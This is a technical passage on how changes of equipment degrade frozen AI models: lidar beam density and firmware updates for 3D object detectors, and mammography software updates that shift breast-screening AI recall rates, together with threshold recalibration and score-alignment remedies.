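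The beams of the 40-beam sensor, which comes from ONCE, span 40°. With even spacing they would be 1° apart, much closer to the spacing of the 32-beam sensor than to that of the 64-beam one. Yet the detectors trained on 64 beams scored almost the same on it, and PointRCNN scored higher. Fang and colleagues explain that the 40-beam and 64-beam sensors distribute their vertical angles similarly. Presumably the 40-beam sensor concentrates its beams near the horizon, where distant cars and pedestrians appear. Someone choosing a replacement should therefore compare beam angles as well as the number of beams.

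Upgrading to a lidar with more beams gave less encouraging results than at Bosch. A CenterPoint detector trained on 16 beams scored 47.6 on 16 beams, 48.7 on 32 and 17.4 on 64. Its average precision for pedestrians fell from 34.4 on 16 beams to 5.4 on 64. Of the five detectors trained on 32 beams, four lost 3 to 8 points on 64 beams and the fifth, PointRCNN, barely changed.

The size of the increase in beam density may explain much of this. If the beams are evenly spaced, the gaps between them shrink by a factor of about 1.5 from the 16-beam to the 32-beam sensor, 3 from 32 to 64, and 4.7 from 16 to 64. The losses grow in the same order. A pedestrian who used to appear as two rows of points and now appears as nine or ten looks unlike anything in the training data. Bosch's finding that denser data helps any model covers only one moderate upgrade, and a frozen model may fail badly after a large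 one.

### Thinning the training data

An operator moving to a sparser lidar can thin the old training scans to match and keep their labels. Fang and colleagues did this by finding the nearest scan line in the 64-beam data for each beam of the new sensor and discarding the rest. The PV-RCNN detector trained on the thinned scans scored 52.3 on the 32-beam sensor, up from 39.9, and 44.9 on the 16-beam sensor, up from 27.5. In both cases, this closed more than 90% of the gap between the unadapted detector and one trained on the new sensor's own labelled data. Two general methods for moving detectors between datasets, SN and ST3D, changed the scores by less than half a point. They mainly correct for differences in car size, and car sizes did not differ here.

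Wei, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *LiDAR Distillation*, combine thinning with a second network that acts as a teacher. To get from 64 beams to 16, the method works as follows:

1. Train a detector, the teacher, on the original 64-beam scans.
2. Sort the points of each scan into beams by grouping their vertical angles, since many datasets don't record which beam a point came from. Drop every second beam.
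3. Copy the teacher's weights into a second detector, the student, and train it on the 32-beam version. The student learns from the labels and also tries to reproduce the teacher's internal features.
4. Make the student the new teacher, thin the scans to 16 beams, and repeat.

The student minimises

L = L_labels + λ × L_mimic

where L_labels is the usual detection error, L_mimic is the average distance between the teacher's and the student's features in regions likely to contain an object, and λ, set to 1, weights the second term. If the new sensor also measures fewer points per beam, the last round removes points along each beam too.

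The number of beams to keep depends on the field of view. The nuScenes lidar spreads 32 beams over 40°, while the main Waymo lidar has 64 beams over 20°. Wei and colleagues therefore thin the Waymo scans to 16 beams instead of 32 to match the beam density of nuScenes.

They first tested the method on KITTI by removing beams from the test scans, so that nothing else changed. The table shows the average precision of PointPillars for cars of moderate difficulty:

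| Test scans | No adaptation | ST3D | LiDAR Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 beams | 65.9 | 57.6 | 70.2 |
| 16 beams | 47.5 | 42.4 | 59.9 |
| 16 beams, half the points in each | 38.8 | 37.0 | 55.2 |

On the 32-beam scans, thinning the training data alone raised the score to 67.0, and the teacher added the other 3.1 points. On the 16-beam scans, using a teacher trained only on the full 64-beam scans gave a score of 58.8, just about one point below the stepwise method.

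This test favours the method, because the training and test scans come from the same lidar and have lost beams in a similar way. A move from Waymo to nuScenes involved two real lidars, as well as different cities and cars. In that test, average precision rose from 12.1 to 19.1 for PointPillars and from 17.2 to 22.9 for SECOND. These scores are still low, but the gains were larger than those from ST3D alone.

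Thinning lowers accuracy on the original sensor, which is a problem for a fleet that keeps both sensors. The SECOND detector adapted to nuScenes scored 40.0 on Waymo's own 64-beam data, down from 54.0. The fleet's operator would need one model per sensor or a model trained on a mixture of scans. Soum-Fontez and colleagues trained on a mixture, drawing equal numbers of scans from several datasets and pasting objects from one dataset into scenes from another. They report better results on datasets not used in training.

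Filling in the missing beams at run time, to give a frozen model the point density it was trained on, worked poorly. Wei and colleagues turned 32-beam scans into images and enlarged them to 64 rows. The frozen detector scored 65.9 on the original sparse scans, 54.6 after simple interpolation and 62.6 after enlargement with a neural network that sharpens images. The added points were noisy and distorted the shapes of objects. Thinning the scans from a denser new lidar at run time invents no points, so it may be the safer way to handle a large upgrade, though it gives up the extra detail that the operator paid for.

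### Other scan patterns and coloured points

Some lidars, such as Livox's solid-state sensors, scan in a curved pattern instead of horizontal rings. The pattern is denser towards the centre and doesn't repeat from one frame to the next. Fang and colleagues simulated a set of six of these sensors. The CenterPoint detector trained on 64 rotating beams lost 15.8 points on this set, less than half of what it lost on the 32-beam rotating lidar, so density can matter more than pattern. But the simulation used the same Livox pattern in every frame, and the changing pattern of a real sensor could cause a larger loss.

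Newer sensors exceed the densities in these studies. In May 2026 Ouster announced its Rev8 generation, which includes the 256-beam OS1 Max. According to the company's announcement, carried in RoboticsTomorrow's *Ouster Releases The REV8 OS Family* (2026), the OS1 Max has twice the range and resolution of the previous generation. With its beams spread evenly over 45°, about 15 would hit the pedestrian at 40 m, compared with 6.4 in the earlier example. In the LiDAR-CS results, detectors tolerated a 1.5-fold increase in density well and a threefold increase less well, so the effect of a doubling is hard to predict without a test.

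Rev8 lidars also record a colour for each point. A frozen model trained on position and brightness has no input for colour, so it cannot use the new data. A retrained model could, but would then depend on properties that change when a camera is replaced, such as colour response and exposure. Soum-Fontez and colleagues note that the difference between day and night, a major problem for cameras, is negligible for lidar data. The difference would no longer be negligible for a network that relied on coloured points.

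### What a firmware update changes

Replacing a lidar can force a firmware change. Ouster's *Changelog* lists version 4.0, from July 2026, as compatible only with Rev8 and later hardware, and Ouster's *Calibrated Reflectivity* says that Rev8 needs version 4.0 or later, so an operator who replaces a Rev7 lidar with a Rev8 one can't keep the old firmware. On existing sensors, customers choose whether to download and install each update, but they are often not the team that trained the model.

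Some firmware updates change which points a lidar returns. Version 1.6.0 of Ouster's firmware changed the algorithm that detects faint echoes. Ouster's *The Over-The-Air Good Life* reports 5 to 15% more range and fewer false points. In its example, the same sensor received many more points from a building 130 m away and detected the road surface out to 50 m instead of 45 m. Velodyne's 2017 firmware for the HDL-32E changed the filter that removes false points caused by sunlight, which Velodyne lists as an improvement. According to a second Velodyne manual, an update for another model changed how the sensor suppresses interference between its lasers.

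Version 3.1 of Ouster's firmware, from 2024, reduced the minimum range from 50 cm to zero, with 30 and 50 cm as alternative settings (Ouster). At zero, a roof rack or bumper within half a metre of the sensor would appear in the point cloud for the first time. The same version also lets users choose whether the strongest, nearest or farthest of two returns comes first. If a pulse clips a pedestrian's sleeve and then hits a wall, switching from "nearest" to "farthest" moves the point from the sleeve to the wall for a detector that reads only the first return.

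Other firmware updates change where points appear. Ouster's *New Lidar Firmware v1.12* says the update corrected two errors with retroreflective objects such as street signs, which had appeared 20 to 40 cm too close and had false points around their edges. It also says that a sensor can't return to earlier firmware afterwards, so an operator who finds that a detector has got worse couldn't reverse the update. Version 1.13 reduced the distance steps from 1.2 cm to 0.3 cm and roughly halved the noise, according to a summary by Level Five Supplies, a reseller. Version 3.0.1 updated the numbers that software uses to convert distances into coordinates on two Rev7 models.

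Firmware updates can also change timing and orientation. Version 1.12 reversed signs in the data from the built-in motion sensor, which software can use to correct a scan for the vehicle's own movement. A car turning at 30° a second turns 3° during a 0.1-second scan, enough to shift an object 30 m away by 1.6 m. Software that still expected the old signs could correct the scan in the wrong direction and double that error. Velodyne's 2017 update changed the phase-lock setting, which determines where the lidar points at a given moment, from hundredths of a degree to whole degrees. An old value left in a configuration file could put the lidar out of sync with the cameras.

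Ouster's *Firmware 2.4* changed the values that software uses to align the rows of a scan when laying it out as an image, so a network that reads scans as images could receive a shifted picture. The changelog of Ouster's driver for ROS, an open-source robotics platform, records a fix for flat scans that looked different with firmware older than 2.4.

A few changes cause visible failures. Ouster warns in *Firmware v2.0 optimizes data processing and boosts sensor performance for all sensors* that the new data format will break existing drivers for its first-generation 16- and 32-beam sensors. This is inconvenient but safer than a change that alters the contents of a point cloud that still loads.

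### Brightness values

Ouster has changed how its sensors report brightness more than once. An earlier manual describes a 16-bit value whose calibration was not yet rigorous. Firmware version 2.1.0 replaced it with an 8-bit value and a new calibration. A program that still divided by the 16-bit maximum of 65,535 would scale every brightness to below 0.004, nearly removing the signal.

On the 8-bit scale, values from 0 to 100 give the percentage of light that an ordinary matt surface reflects. Values from 101 to 255 cover retroreflectors that return up to 864 times as much light as a perfect white surface. This part of the scale is logarithmic, and each doubling of the returned light adds about 16. A sign that returns 50 times as much light as a white wall has a value of about 190, less than twice the wall's 100. Another manufacturer's scale could give quite different numbers for the same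 two surfaces.

Two sensors of the same model with the same firmware can also give different brightness values. Version 3.2 of Ouster's firmware, from February 2026, introduced a second calibration that improves these values at all distances, especially close range. But only sensors that Ouster calibrated at the factory on version 3.2 or later can use it. If a fleet operator updates all its lidars and then replaces a broken one, the new sensor will use the new calibration and the others an older one. A setting can make the new sensor use the older calibration, but Ouster advises customers to change this setting only under its guidance. Ouster's *Firmware 3.2* also reports fewer false and missing points near safety vests and street signs, so the update affects their shape in the point cloud too.

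Ouster's posts illustrate their improvements with images of point clouds but don't report a detector's accuracy before and after an update. The nearest evidence on brightness is indirect. Soum-Fontez and colleagues left brightness out of their detectors' input because each dataset encodes it with its own proprietary function. Wei and colleagues used only the three coordinates, to keep the format the same across datasets. Neither paper measured how much omitting brightness reduces accuracy, or how much a mismatched scale would have reduced it. A developer who expects to change lidars could also omit brightness, but would lose a cue that helps with flat objects such as lane markings.

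The density results are a rough guide to updates that add or remove points. A 5 to 15% gain in range is a smaller change than the 1.5-fold increase in density that the simulated detectors tolerated, so it would probably do little harm on its own. Those results don't cover the effects of a 30 cm shift in distance or a new brightness scale. To measure those effects, an operator could mount two lidars of the same model side by side, one with the old firmware and one with the new, and compare the detector's output.

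## Software updates to breast-screening equipment

The evidence on lidar firmware is indirect, but a breast-screening study directly measured an update's effect on a model. In *Impact of different mammography systems on artificial intelligence performance*, de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) used three years of records from machines in everyday use and found that a software update to the X-ray equipment roughly tripled the number of women a commercial AI would have recalled.

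### Five machines in north-east Scotland

The public screening service based in Aberdeen invites women aged about 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. Two people read each mammogram, and if they disagree, a third decides. The researchers used 55,916 screens from April 2016 to March 2019, all taken on five Selenia Dimensions units made by the US company Hologic. At the start, the researchers knew of no differences between the units.

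The AI was Mia, version 2.0.1, from Kheiron Medical Technologies in London. It reads the four standard views, two of each breast, and gives the case a score from 0 to 1. A positive output is a recommendation to recall the woman. Mia ran on archived images, so its output did not affect anyone's care.

At Kheiron's standard threshold of 0.1117, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the screening service had recalled. Mia still ranked the cases well, with an AUC of 0.95, so the main problem was the threshold. Kheiron had trained Mia on images from several manufacturers' machines, including Hologic's, but had never evaluated it on this model of machine. Mia's earlier calibration had used an older Hologic machine, the Lorad Selenia.

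The researchers then gave Kheiron 16,204 screens from the Scottish service, and the company chose a local threshold of 0.2938. With this threshold, Mia's recall rate jumped partway through the study on four of the five units, on a different date for each.

### Tracing the jump to an update

A change in the women attending, or in the season, would probably have affected all the units at about the same time, so the staggered dates suggested that the machines were the cause. Mammograms come in a standard medical format, DICOM, whose header records details such as the software version that produced the image. The headers showed that each jump coincided with that unit's upgrade from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia itself did not change, and the fifth unit, a mobile one, stayed on version 1.7 throughout.

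The table compares Mia with the first human reader. Sensitivity is the share of cancers for which the reader recommended a recall, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader did not recall.

| | Version 1.7 | Version 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, monthly recall rate | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
| First reader, monthly recall rate | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |
| First reader, sensitivity | 85.4% (328 of 384 cancers) | 87.9% (58 of 66 cancers) |
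| First reader, specificity | 95.1% | 95.6% |

Some monthly figures come from few women. The highest, 38.6%, is 86 out of 223, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. But even the lowest month after the upgrade was far above the highest month before it. The same machines also X-rayed women from the same region before and after, so differences between patients are less likely to explain the rise than they are in the comparison of retinal camera brands.

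The human reader's results barely changed, so a clinic that judged the upgrade by how well its staff read the new images would have found nothing wrong.

### One threshold for each version

Kheiron then set separate thresholds of 0.2712 for images taken before the upgrade and 0.4319 for those taken after it. A woman whose mammogram scored 0.35 would be recalled under the old software but not the new. Few cancers dated from after the upgrade, so the researchers gave Kheiron 35 more from one of the upgraded units to make the second threshold less sensitive to chance.

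They tested the result on 45,444 screens that had played no part in the calibration:

| | Women recalled | Recall rate | Cancers found, of 303 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, standard threshold | 21,929 | 48.3% | 298 |
| Mia, one threshold per version | 5,896 | 13.0% | 277 |
| First human reader | 2,446 | 5.4% | 261 |

With the new thresholds, Mia recommended recall for about 16,000 fewer women but did not flag 21 cancers that it would otherwise have flagged. It still recalled more than twice as many women as the first reader did. It would also have recalled 47 of the 138 women in the test data whom routine reading had cleared but whose cancers appeared between screening rounds.

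The 13.0% rate is an average over both software versions, and about 82% of the screens in the full dataset came from before the upgrades. A rate of 12% before and 17.5% after would give roughly the same average, so the 13.0% is weak evidence that the second threshold fully corrected the jump.

There is even less evidence on whether Mia detected cancer as well after the upgrade as before. With only 66 cancers, a measured sensitivity of 88% would be compatible with a true value from about 78% to 94%. The study was retrospective and covered one AI product in one region, with mostly White patients. Two of its authors worked for Kheiron, although university researchers did the evaluation in a workspace that Kheiron could not access. De Vries and colleagues call for independent tests of whether a threshold carries over to another site with the same machine and software version.

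### Later experience in Aberdeen and London

The Aberdeen service used Mia on live cases between February and October 2023 in a study called GEMINI. Because of the earlier finding, the team paused all hardware and software changes to the mammography machines during the study (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). Kheiron recommended recalibrating first, but the team lacked the time and approvals, so it reused thresholds derived from the older data.

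Mia recalled 14.6% of 10,889 women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier study. The researchers suggest that the increase may be due to natural variation or to a software change before the study began, since the machines were now running version 1.10. Mia had also been updated from version 2 to version 3, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the equipment.

In GEMINI, senior readers rechecked cases that Mia had recommended for recall but the human readers had not. They rechecked 1,345 cases, recalled 55 women and found 11 additional cancers. If an update had tripled Mia's recall rate during the study, they would have had more than 4,000 cases to recheck. Most of the extra work would have been wasted if the population being screened had not changed, as in the earlier study.

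The recall rate of a different AI, developed by Google, also varied between machines. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI recalled 10.9% of 4,692 women X-rayed on the Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of 77,840 X-rayed on the older Lorad Selenia. Mia's first miscalibration involved the same two Hologic models. The two groups of women differed, so the machines may not account for the whole gap.

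Kelly and colleagues also ran the Google system in the background at two London screening services in the winter of 2023–24, with thresholds based on data from about 2016. It recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the team raised the thresholds, and the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. Its AUC for individual breasts was 0.98, as high as in the older data. The researchers attribute the initial excess to newer machines, changes in how the human readers worked, and differences in the women screened. The effect of equipment is clearer in the Scottish case because the equipment changed on known dates.

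Resetting a threshold can require a lot of data. For *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, part of the same research programme as the London trial, the AI's developer used 10,000 cases from each screening centre to choose the local threshold. It said it would do the same before any clinical use in the national programme. The Aberdeen service contributed about 18,600 screens a year to the first study. At that rate, it would need more than six months after an update to collect 10,000 new screens, which would include only about 80 cancers found at screening.

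### What the update changed

*A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) gives a different account of the Scottish update. It identifies the software responsible as version 1.10.0.412 and describes a retrospective study, evidently the same one, in which an AI recalled about four times as many cases after an upgrade that made a barely visible change to image sharpness.

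The version number is almost certainly wrong. De Vries and colleagues read versions 1.7 and 1.8 from the image headers, and their screens ended in March 2019. Hologic's document list, *Selenia Dimensions Mammography System Package Inserts/IFUs*, includes release notes for version 1.8.3 dated February 2015 and for 1.9 dated December 2017. The oldest dated notes for 1.10 are a second revision from August 2019, five months after the last screen. An earlier revision must have existed, but it would have had to appear well before then for four units to be running the software during the study. Mackenzie and colleagues may have confused the update with a later one, since the Aberdeen machines had version 1.10 by 2023.

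The threefold figure also fits the data better than the fourfold one. The lowest and highest monthly rates both rose by a factor of 2.9. Only a comparison of selected months, such as a low one before the upgrade and a high one after it, can give a factor of four.

The claim about sharpness is harder to check. De Vries and colleagues say only that the update included several enhancements that may affect the images. Mackenzie and colleagues list the changes in several Hologic versions, but not in 1.8. For 1.10.0.412, they list a higher dose for breasts up to 50 mm thick, an optional change to the bright line at the skin's edge, and optional masking of implants. None of these is a general change in sharpness, so the list doesn't support the claim even for that version.

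Hologic stores its image-processing settings in one header field, which has 122 subfields in their images from the 1.7 versions and 125 in those from versions 1.8.3 to 1.9.1. The upgrade to 1.8 therefore probably added processing settings, but the names and values are too cryptic to show what they do.

The link between the upgrade and the jump in Mia's scores is well supported, but the cause in the image is unidentified. A change in sharpness is plausible, as are changes in contrast, noise and the treatment of the skin's edge, all of which past mammography updates have altered.

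### Processed and unprocessed mammograms

Digital mammography produces two kinds of image. Mackenzie and Loveland explain in *Testing the quality of image processing for human and AI readers* that a "for processing" image has only been corrected for unevenness in the detector and the X-ray beam. A "for presentation" image is processed further to suit the person reading it, with steps such as noise reduction, sharpening and contrast adjustment. The "for processing" image is the closest equivalent of a camera's raw image, and the "for presentation" image is the closest equivalent of an ISP's output.

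Companies currently design breast-screening AI for processed images, largely because hospitals rarely keep the raw ones. A developer needs many images with known outcomes, and ideally counts a mammogram as normal only after the woman's next screening, which in the UK is three years later. The images therefore have to come from archives and are at least a few years old when training starts, so some may have been processed by software that clinics no longer use.

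Mackenzie and colleagues argue for training AI on "for processing" images, which may contain more information and should change less over time. Hospitals would have to start storing these images and send them to the AI, while radiologists continued to read the processed versions.

Using unprocessed images would protect a model against changes in processing but not against changes in how the X-ray is taken. For example, the higher dose in version 1.10.0.412 reduces noise in both processed and unprocessed images. Replacing the detector could even harm a model that uses unprocessed images more than one that uses processed images, as changing the sensor did in the camera experiments. But if processing software changes more often than detectors do, unprocessed images are probably the more stable input.

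An engineer could also find out what an update changes by running the same stored images through the old and new processing software, much as Oala and colleagues did with raw microscope and drone images. The engineer could then switch individual settings to see which one changed the AI's scores. No such test exists for the Scottish update.

### How much UK machines vary

The audit by Mackenzie and colleagues shows how common such differences are. Medical physics departments, which check the quality of X-ray equipment, regularly X-ray a test object called TORMAM that has breast-like structures. The researchers asked 35 UK departments for the header data from these images, and 28 replied. The data covers 498 machines between January 2023 and February 2024.

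| Model | Machines | Workstation software versions | Image-processing versions or settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm Amulet | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| GE Essential | 19 | 6 | 3 |
| GE Pristina | 116 | 4 | 3 |
| Hologic Selenia Dimensions | 126 | 7 | 4 |
| Hologic 3Dimensions | 155 | 4 | 5 |
| Siemens Inspiration | 43 | 6 | 10 |
| Siemens Revelation | 32 | 2 | 6 |

Some of the variation is deliberate. The seven Fujifilm machines belonged to five screening units, and each had its own processing settings. One Siemens site used a processing profile named after the site, with values that no other Siemens machine in the audit shared. The GE machines used three levels of sharpening.

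Dose also varied. Siemens engineers can set it at a clinic's request, and the settings ranged from 80% to 150% of the standard. Of the 75 Siemens machines, 25 used the standard dose and 45 used more. If the random arrival of X-ray photons is the main source of noise, the signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the dose, so it is about 22% higher at 150% than at the standard setting. The machines below 100% all worked without the grid that normally blocks scattered X-rays and corrected for the scatter in software, which also changes the image.

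An AI model validated on a "Siemens Inspiration" or a "Selenia Dimensions" has therefore been tested on only some of the kinds of images that machines with that name produce. The software version isn't enough to identify the processing either, because the researchers found between one and five different combinations of processing settings within each group of related Hologic versions.

A study of 410 test images, which one physics department collected from 26 Hologic machines between 2011 and 2024, found between two and six software versions in use at any one time. Version 1.8.3.63 remained in use for ten years, while others lasted only a year or two. An AI supplier can't assume that machines will be updated together, or that an old version will disappear soon after a new one comes out.

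The researchers audited settings but did not run an AI model on the images, and some of the differences may not affect a model's output. The test object also isn't very breast-like, so processing may change its image differently from that of a real breast. In one comparison, however, the same Fujifilm machine imaged the same test object five months apart, at nearly the same exposure. The contrast was visibly higher after an update to the machine's software and processing settings.

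Standard checks after an update focus on things other than image processing. In its *Selenia Dimensions and 3Dimensions Systems Customer Release Notes* for versions 1.12 and 2.3, Hologic tells the physicist to check that the dose on a test object is similar to the dose before the upgrade. A system could pass this check even if its image processing had changed. Mackenzie and colleagues say that physics departments generally do little routine testing of image processing.

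Users do report faults they can see. In August 2024, Hologic warned in its *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2024) that the same two versions could produce blurry images when combined with C-View, its software for creating a synthetic 2D mammogram. Hologic had received eight complaints and said the blur could lead to misdiagnosis. Mackenzie and colleagues point out that some software changes are irreversible, so a clinic that finds a problem after an update may not be able to return to the earlier version.

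## Why a fixed decision threshold fails after a change

De Vries and colleagues reported that after the Scottish upgrade, Kheiron gave Mia a separate threshold for each software version without changing the model. This works only if the model still ranks cases in the same order, which leaves the AUC unchanged. But new equipment can also change the ranking so that more healthy cases outscore diseased ones. The AUC then falls, and no threshold restores the old performance.

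### A worked example

Suppose that on an old scanner the scores of healthy cases follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of diseased cases have mean 2.5 and the same spread, and the threshold is 1.645. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, then

healthy cases flagged = 1 − Φ(1.645) = 5%

diseased cases flagged = 1 − Φ(1.645 − 2.5) = 80%

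AUC = Φ(2.5 / √2) = 0.96

A new scanner adds 0.75 to every score. The old threshold now flags 18.5% of healthy cases and 95% of diseased ones, but the AUC is still 0.96 because the order of the scores hasn't changed. Raising the threshold by 0.75 restores the original percentages exactly. The table also shows a downward shift in scores and a loss of ranking accuracy, in which the mean score of diseased cases drops to 1.5, perhaps because the new images blur small lesions.

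| Change | Threshold | Healthy flagged | Diseased flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.645 | 5% | 80% | 0.96 |
| All scores rise by 0.75 | 1.645 | 18.5% | 95% | 0.96 |
| All scores fall by 0.75 | 1.645 | 0.8% | 54% | 0.96 |
| Diseased mean drops to 1.5 | 1.645 | 5% | 44% | 0.86 |
| Diseased mean drops to 1.5 | 0.645 | 26% | 80% | 0.86 |

In screening, most of the extra work from the upward slide in scores comes from healthy women. If 8 in 1,000 women have cancer, the slide increases the number flagged in a group of 10,000 from 560 to about 1,900, and the number of cancers among them from 64 to 76. The downward slide is more dangerous because it looks like an improvement. The clinic has less work because the model flags only about 130 women, but the model misses 37 cancers instead of 16.

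### Evidence from different manufacturers

*Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system* (Riveira-Martin, Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2023) reports that an AI ranked mammograms from two manufacturers' machines almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.93 and 0.92. But at a threshold of 10, the AI found 90.1% of the cancers on one manufacturer's images and 81.8% on the other's, with specificities of 86.4% and 89.7%. The two groups of women were different, so the machines may not explain the whole gap, but a buyer comparing only AUCs would have missed it.

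Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, tested three commercial systems on images from VAI.B, a Swedish platform for validating breast-imaging AI. One of the three regions that supplied the images used Philips machines, and the other two used GE machines. For each AI system and manufacturer, the researchers chose the threshold at which the AI found as many cancers per 1,000 examinations as two human readers had. Then they applied each threshold to the other manufacturer's images. The table shows false positives per 1,000 examinations:

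| System | Philips images, Philips threshold | Philips images, GE threshold | GE images, GE threshold | GE images, Philips threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-1 | 42 | 226 | 136 | 30 |
| AI-2 | 62 | 100 | 152 | 92 |
| AI-3 | 37 | 200 | 153 | 46 |

Using the GE threshold on Philips images raised false positives by 442% for AI-1, 63% for AI-2 and 436% for AI-3, and the systems found 11 to 33% more cancers. Using the Philips threshold on GE images reduced false positives by 39 to 78%, but the systems found 13 to 33% fewer cancers.

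The 442% figure compares false positives under the wrong threshold and the right one on the same Philips images, not false positives before and after a clinic replaces GE machines with Philips ones. If a clinic made that change and kept the GE threshold, AI-1's false positives would rise 66%, from 136 to 226 per 1,000, and AI-2's would fall by a third.

The rest of the 442% comes from a difference in ranking, as all three systems had significantly higher AUCs on Philips images than on GE images. To find the same share of cancers, they produced 2.5 to 4 times as many false positives on GE images. The GE thresholds therefore had to be low, and thresholds that low flag many healthy women unnecessarily on Philips images, where the ranking is better. In the worked example, the worse images require a threshold of 0.645, which would flag 26% of healthy cases on the old scanner instead of 5%, although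 the healthy scores are unchanged.

The women in the three regions were similar in age and breast density, so Schurz and colleagues don't consider patient differences the main cause. AUC also differed between the two regions with GE machines, probably because the machines were different models with different software versions.

A clinic that has just replaced a machine has plenty of old cancer images but few new ones, so it may test the AI on old cancers and new healthy cases. Mixing machines this way can distort the AUC. When Schurz and colleagues combined cancers from Philips machines with healthy women from GE machines, all three AUCs were too high, and the opposite combination made them too low. In the worked example, the true AUC on each scanner is 0.96, but new diseased cases and old healthy ones would give 0.99, and old diseased cases and new healthy ones 0.89.

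### Three machines in one Swiss programme

In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) analysed 22,673 mammograms from a screening programme in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen. They ran ProFound AI, a commercial system that gives each case a score from 0 to 100, on images from three types of machine. They chose the threshold that maximised sensitivity plus specificity, first for all the machines together and then for each type.

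| | Siemens | Philips | GE | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median score, all mammograms | 10 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Median score, cancers found at screening | 75 | 28 | 74 | 67 |
| Best threshold | 37 | 16 | 30 | 23 |
| Flagged at the common threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% | 18.6% |
| Flagged at the machine's own threshold | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% | 12.7% |
| Cancers found per 1,000, common threshold | 5.69 | 3.99 | 3.70 | 4.81 |
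| Cancers found per 1,000, own threshold | 5.52 | 4.68 | 3.70 | 4.90 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, two human readers | 5.27 | 5.73 | 3.89 | 5.07 |

Separate thresholds cut the share of mammograms flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% without reducing the number of cancers found. The AI still found slightly fewer cancers than the human readers, and it flagged twice as many cases as the programme's radiologists had discussed in a consensus meeting (6.3%).

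The shortfall came from the Philips machine. Even with a threshold set for that machine, the AI flagged only 27 of the 35 cancers in women X-rayed on it, whereas the human readers recalled 33. Without the Philips machine, the AI found 4.97 cancers per 1,000 and the human readers 4.85. Blum and colleagues suspect that the AI was trained on too few Philips images. According to an executive at iCAD, which makes the AI, most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

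The 77% sensitivity on the Philips machine is based on only 35 cancers, so the true value could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. Choosing and testing the thresholds on the same mammograms also made the results look better than they would on new ones. Still, the Swedish systems did better on Philips than on GE images, while the Swiss one did worst on Philips. A machine's suitability therefore seems to depend on which AI reads its images.

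Separate thresholds can mislead radiologists who see the scores. A score of 28 was typical of a cancer on the Philips machine but well below the Siemens threshold of 37. Blum and colleagues warn that a radiologist who reads images from both machines could dismiss a suspicious case because of its low score.

### Aligning scores without diagnoses

Setting a separate threshold for every kind of machine would be a lot of work for a national programme. The UK audit by Mackenzie and colleagues included seven machine models, with 36 combinations of model and workstation software. Setting each threshold normally takes thousands of cases with known outcomes.

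Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, propose a method that needs no diagnoses, called unsupervised prediction alignment. Several of them worked at Kheiron. The method changes the scores and keeps the threshold:

1. Run the model on a reference set of images from the old scanner and on a recent set from the new one. For each set, calculate F(s), the share of scores at or below s.
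2. Match each new score to the old score that has the same share of cases below it: aligned score = F_old⁻¹(F_new(s)). Draw straight lines between the matched points.
3. Convert every later score from the new scanner in this way and compare it with the old threshold.

In the worked example, about 90% of the old scores are below 1.3 and 90% of the new ones are below 2.05, so the method converts a new score of 2.05 to 1.3. Matching every other rank in the same way subtracts 0.75 from each new score, without anyone having to specify the size of the shift. *A practical work around for breast density distribution discrepancies* (Wagner, Cockmartin and colleagues, 2025) similarly matches percentiles across manufacturers to decide which women count as having very dense breasts.

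Roschewitz and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to find breast cancer and set its threshold where sensitivity and specificity were equal on images from a Hologic scanner. They then tested it on scanners from three other manufacturers, using 1,000 cases for alignment and 2,500 others for evaluation. On the IMS Giotto, alignment raised sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 from 0.30 to 0.65. The same measure went from 0.60 to 0.59 on the Siemens scanner and stayed at 0.64 on the GE scanner. On those two scanners, the change of scanner had moved sensitivity and specificity in opposite directions by nearly equal amounts, and alignment mostly reversed this.

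Unlike a new threshold, alignment also preserves the meaning of the scores. The average gap between the model's stated probabilities and the actual frequency of cancer was 0.13 on the reference images, 0.29 on a new scanner, and 0.14 after alignment. A radiologist who moved between machines could therefore interpret the same score in the same way.

The study also simulated changes over time, with 250 women a week. In one simulation, a new scanner gradually replaced the old one. The software aligned each scanner's scores separately, recalculating the alignment every week from that scanner's previous two weeks of scores. Sensitivity and specificity stayed equal on average with alignment but drifted far apart without it. In another simulation, an update to the image processing suddenly made all images sharper. This immediately shifted the balance between sensitivity and specificity, and alignment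 soon restored it.

The correction lags behind an update because it relies on data from the previous two weeks. In the first week after the update, the software still aligns the new scores as if they came from the old images. In the second week, half of its data still comes from before the update. About 500 women would therefore receive scores with the wrong correction or only part of the right one. The simulated update also changed only sharpness, while a real one may change several image properties.

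The method gave good results with data from only 250 women on the new scanner. But the model in these tests flagged roughly one healthy image in six, and a stricter threshold would need more data. A threshold meant to flag 5% of women would flag only about 12 of 250, and chance alone could make that number anything from 6 to 19.

### When the patients change too

Alignment gives the new scores the same distribution as the old ones, whatever caused the difference. If scores rise because more patients are ill, alignment lowers them as if the scanner had caused the rise.

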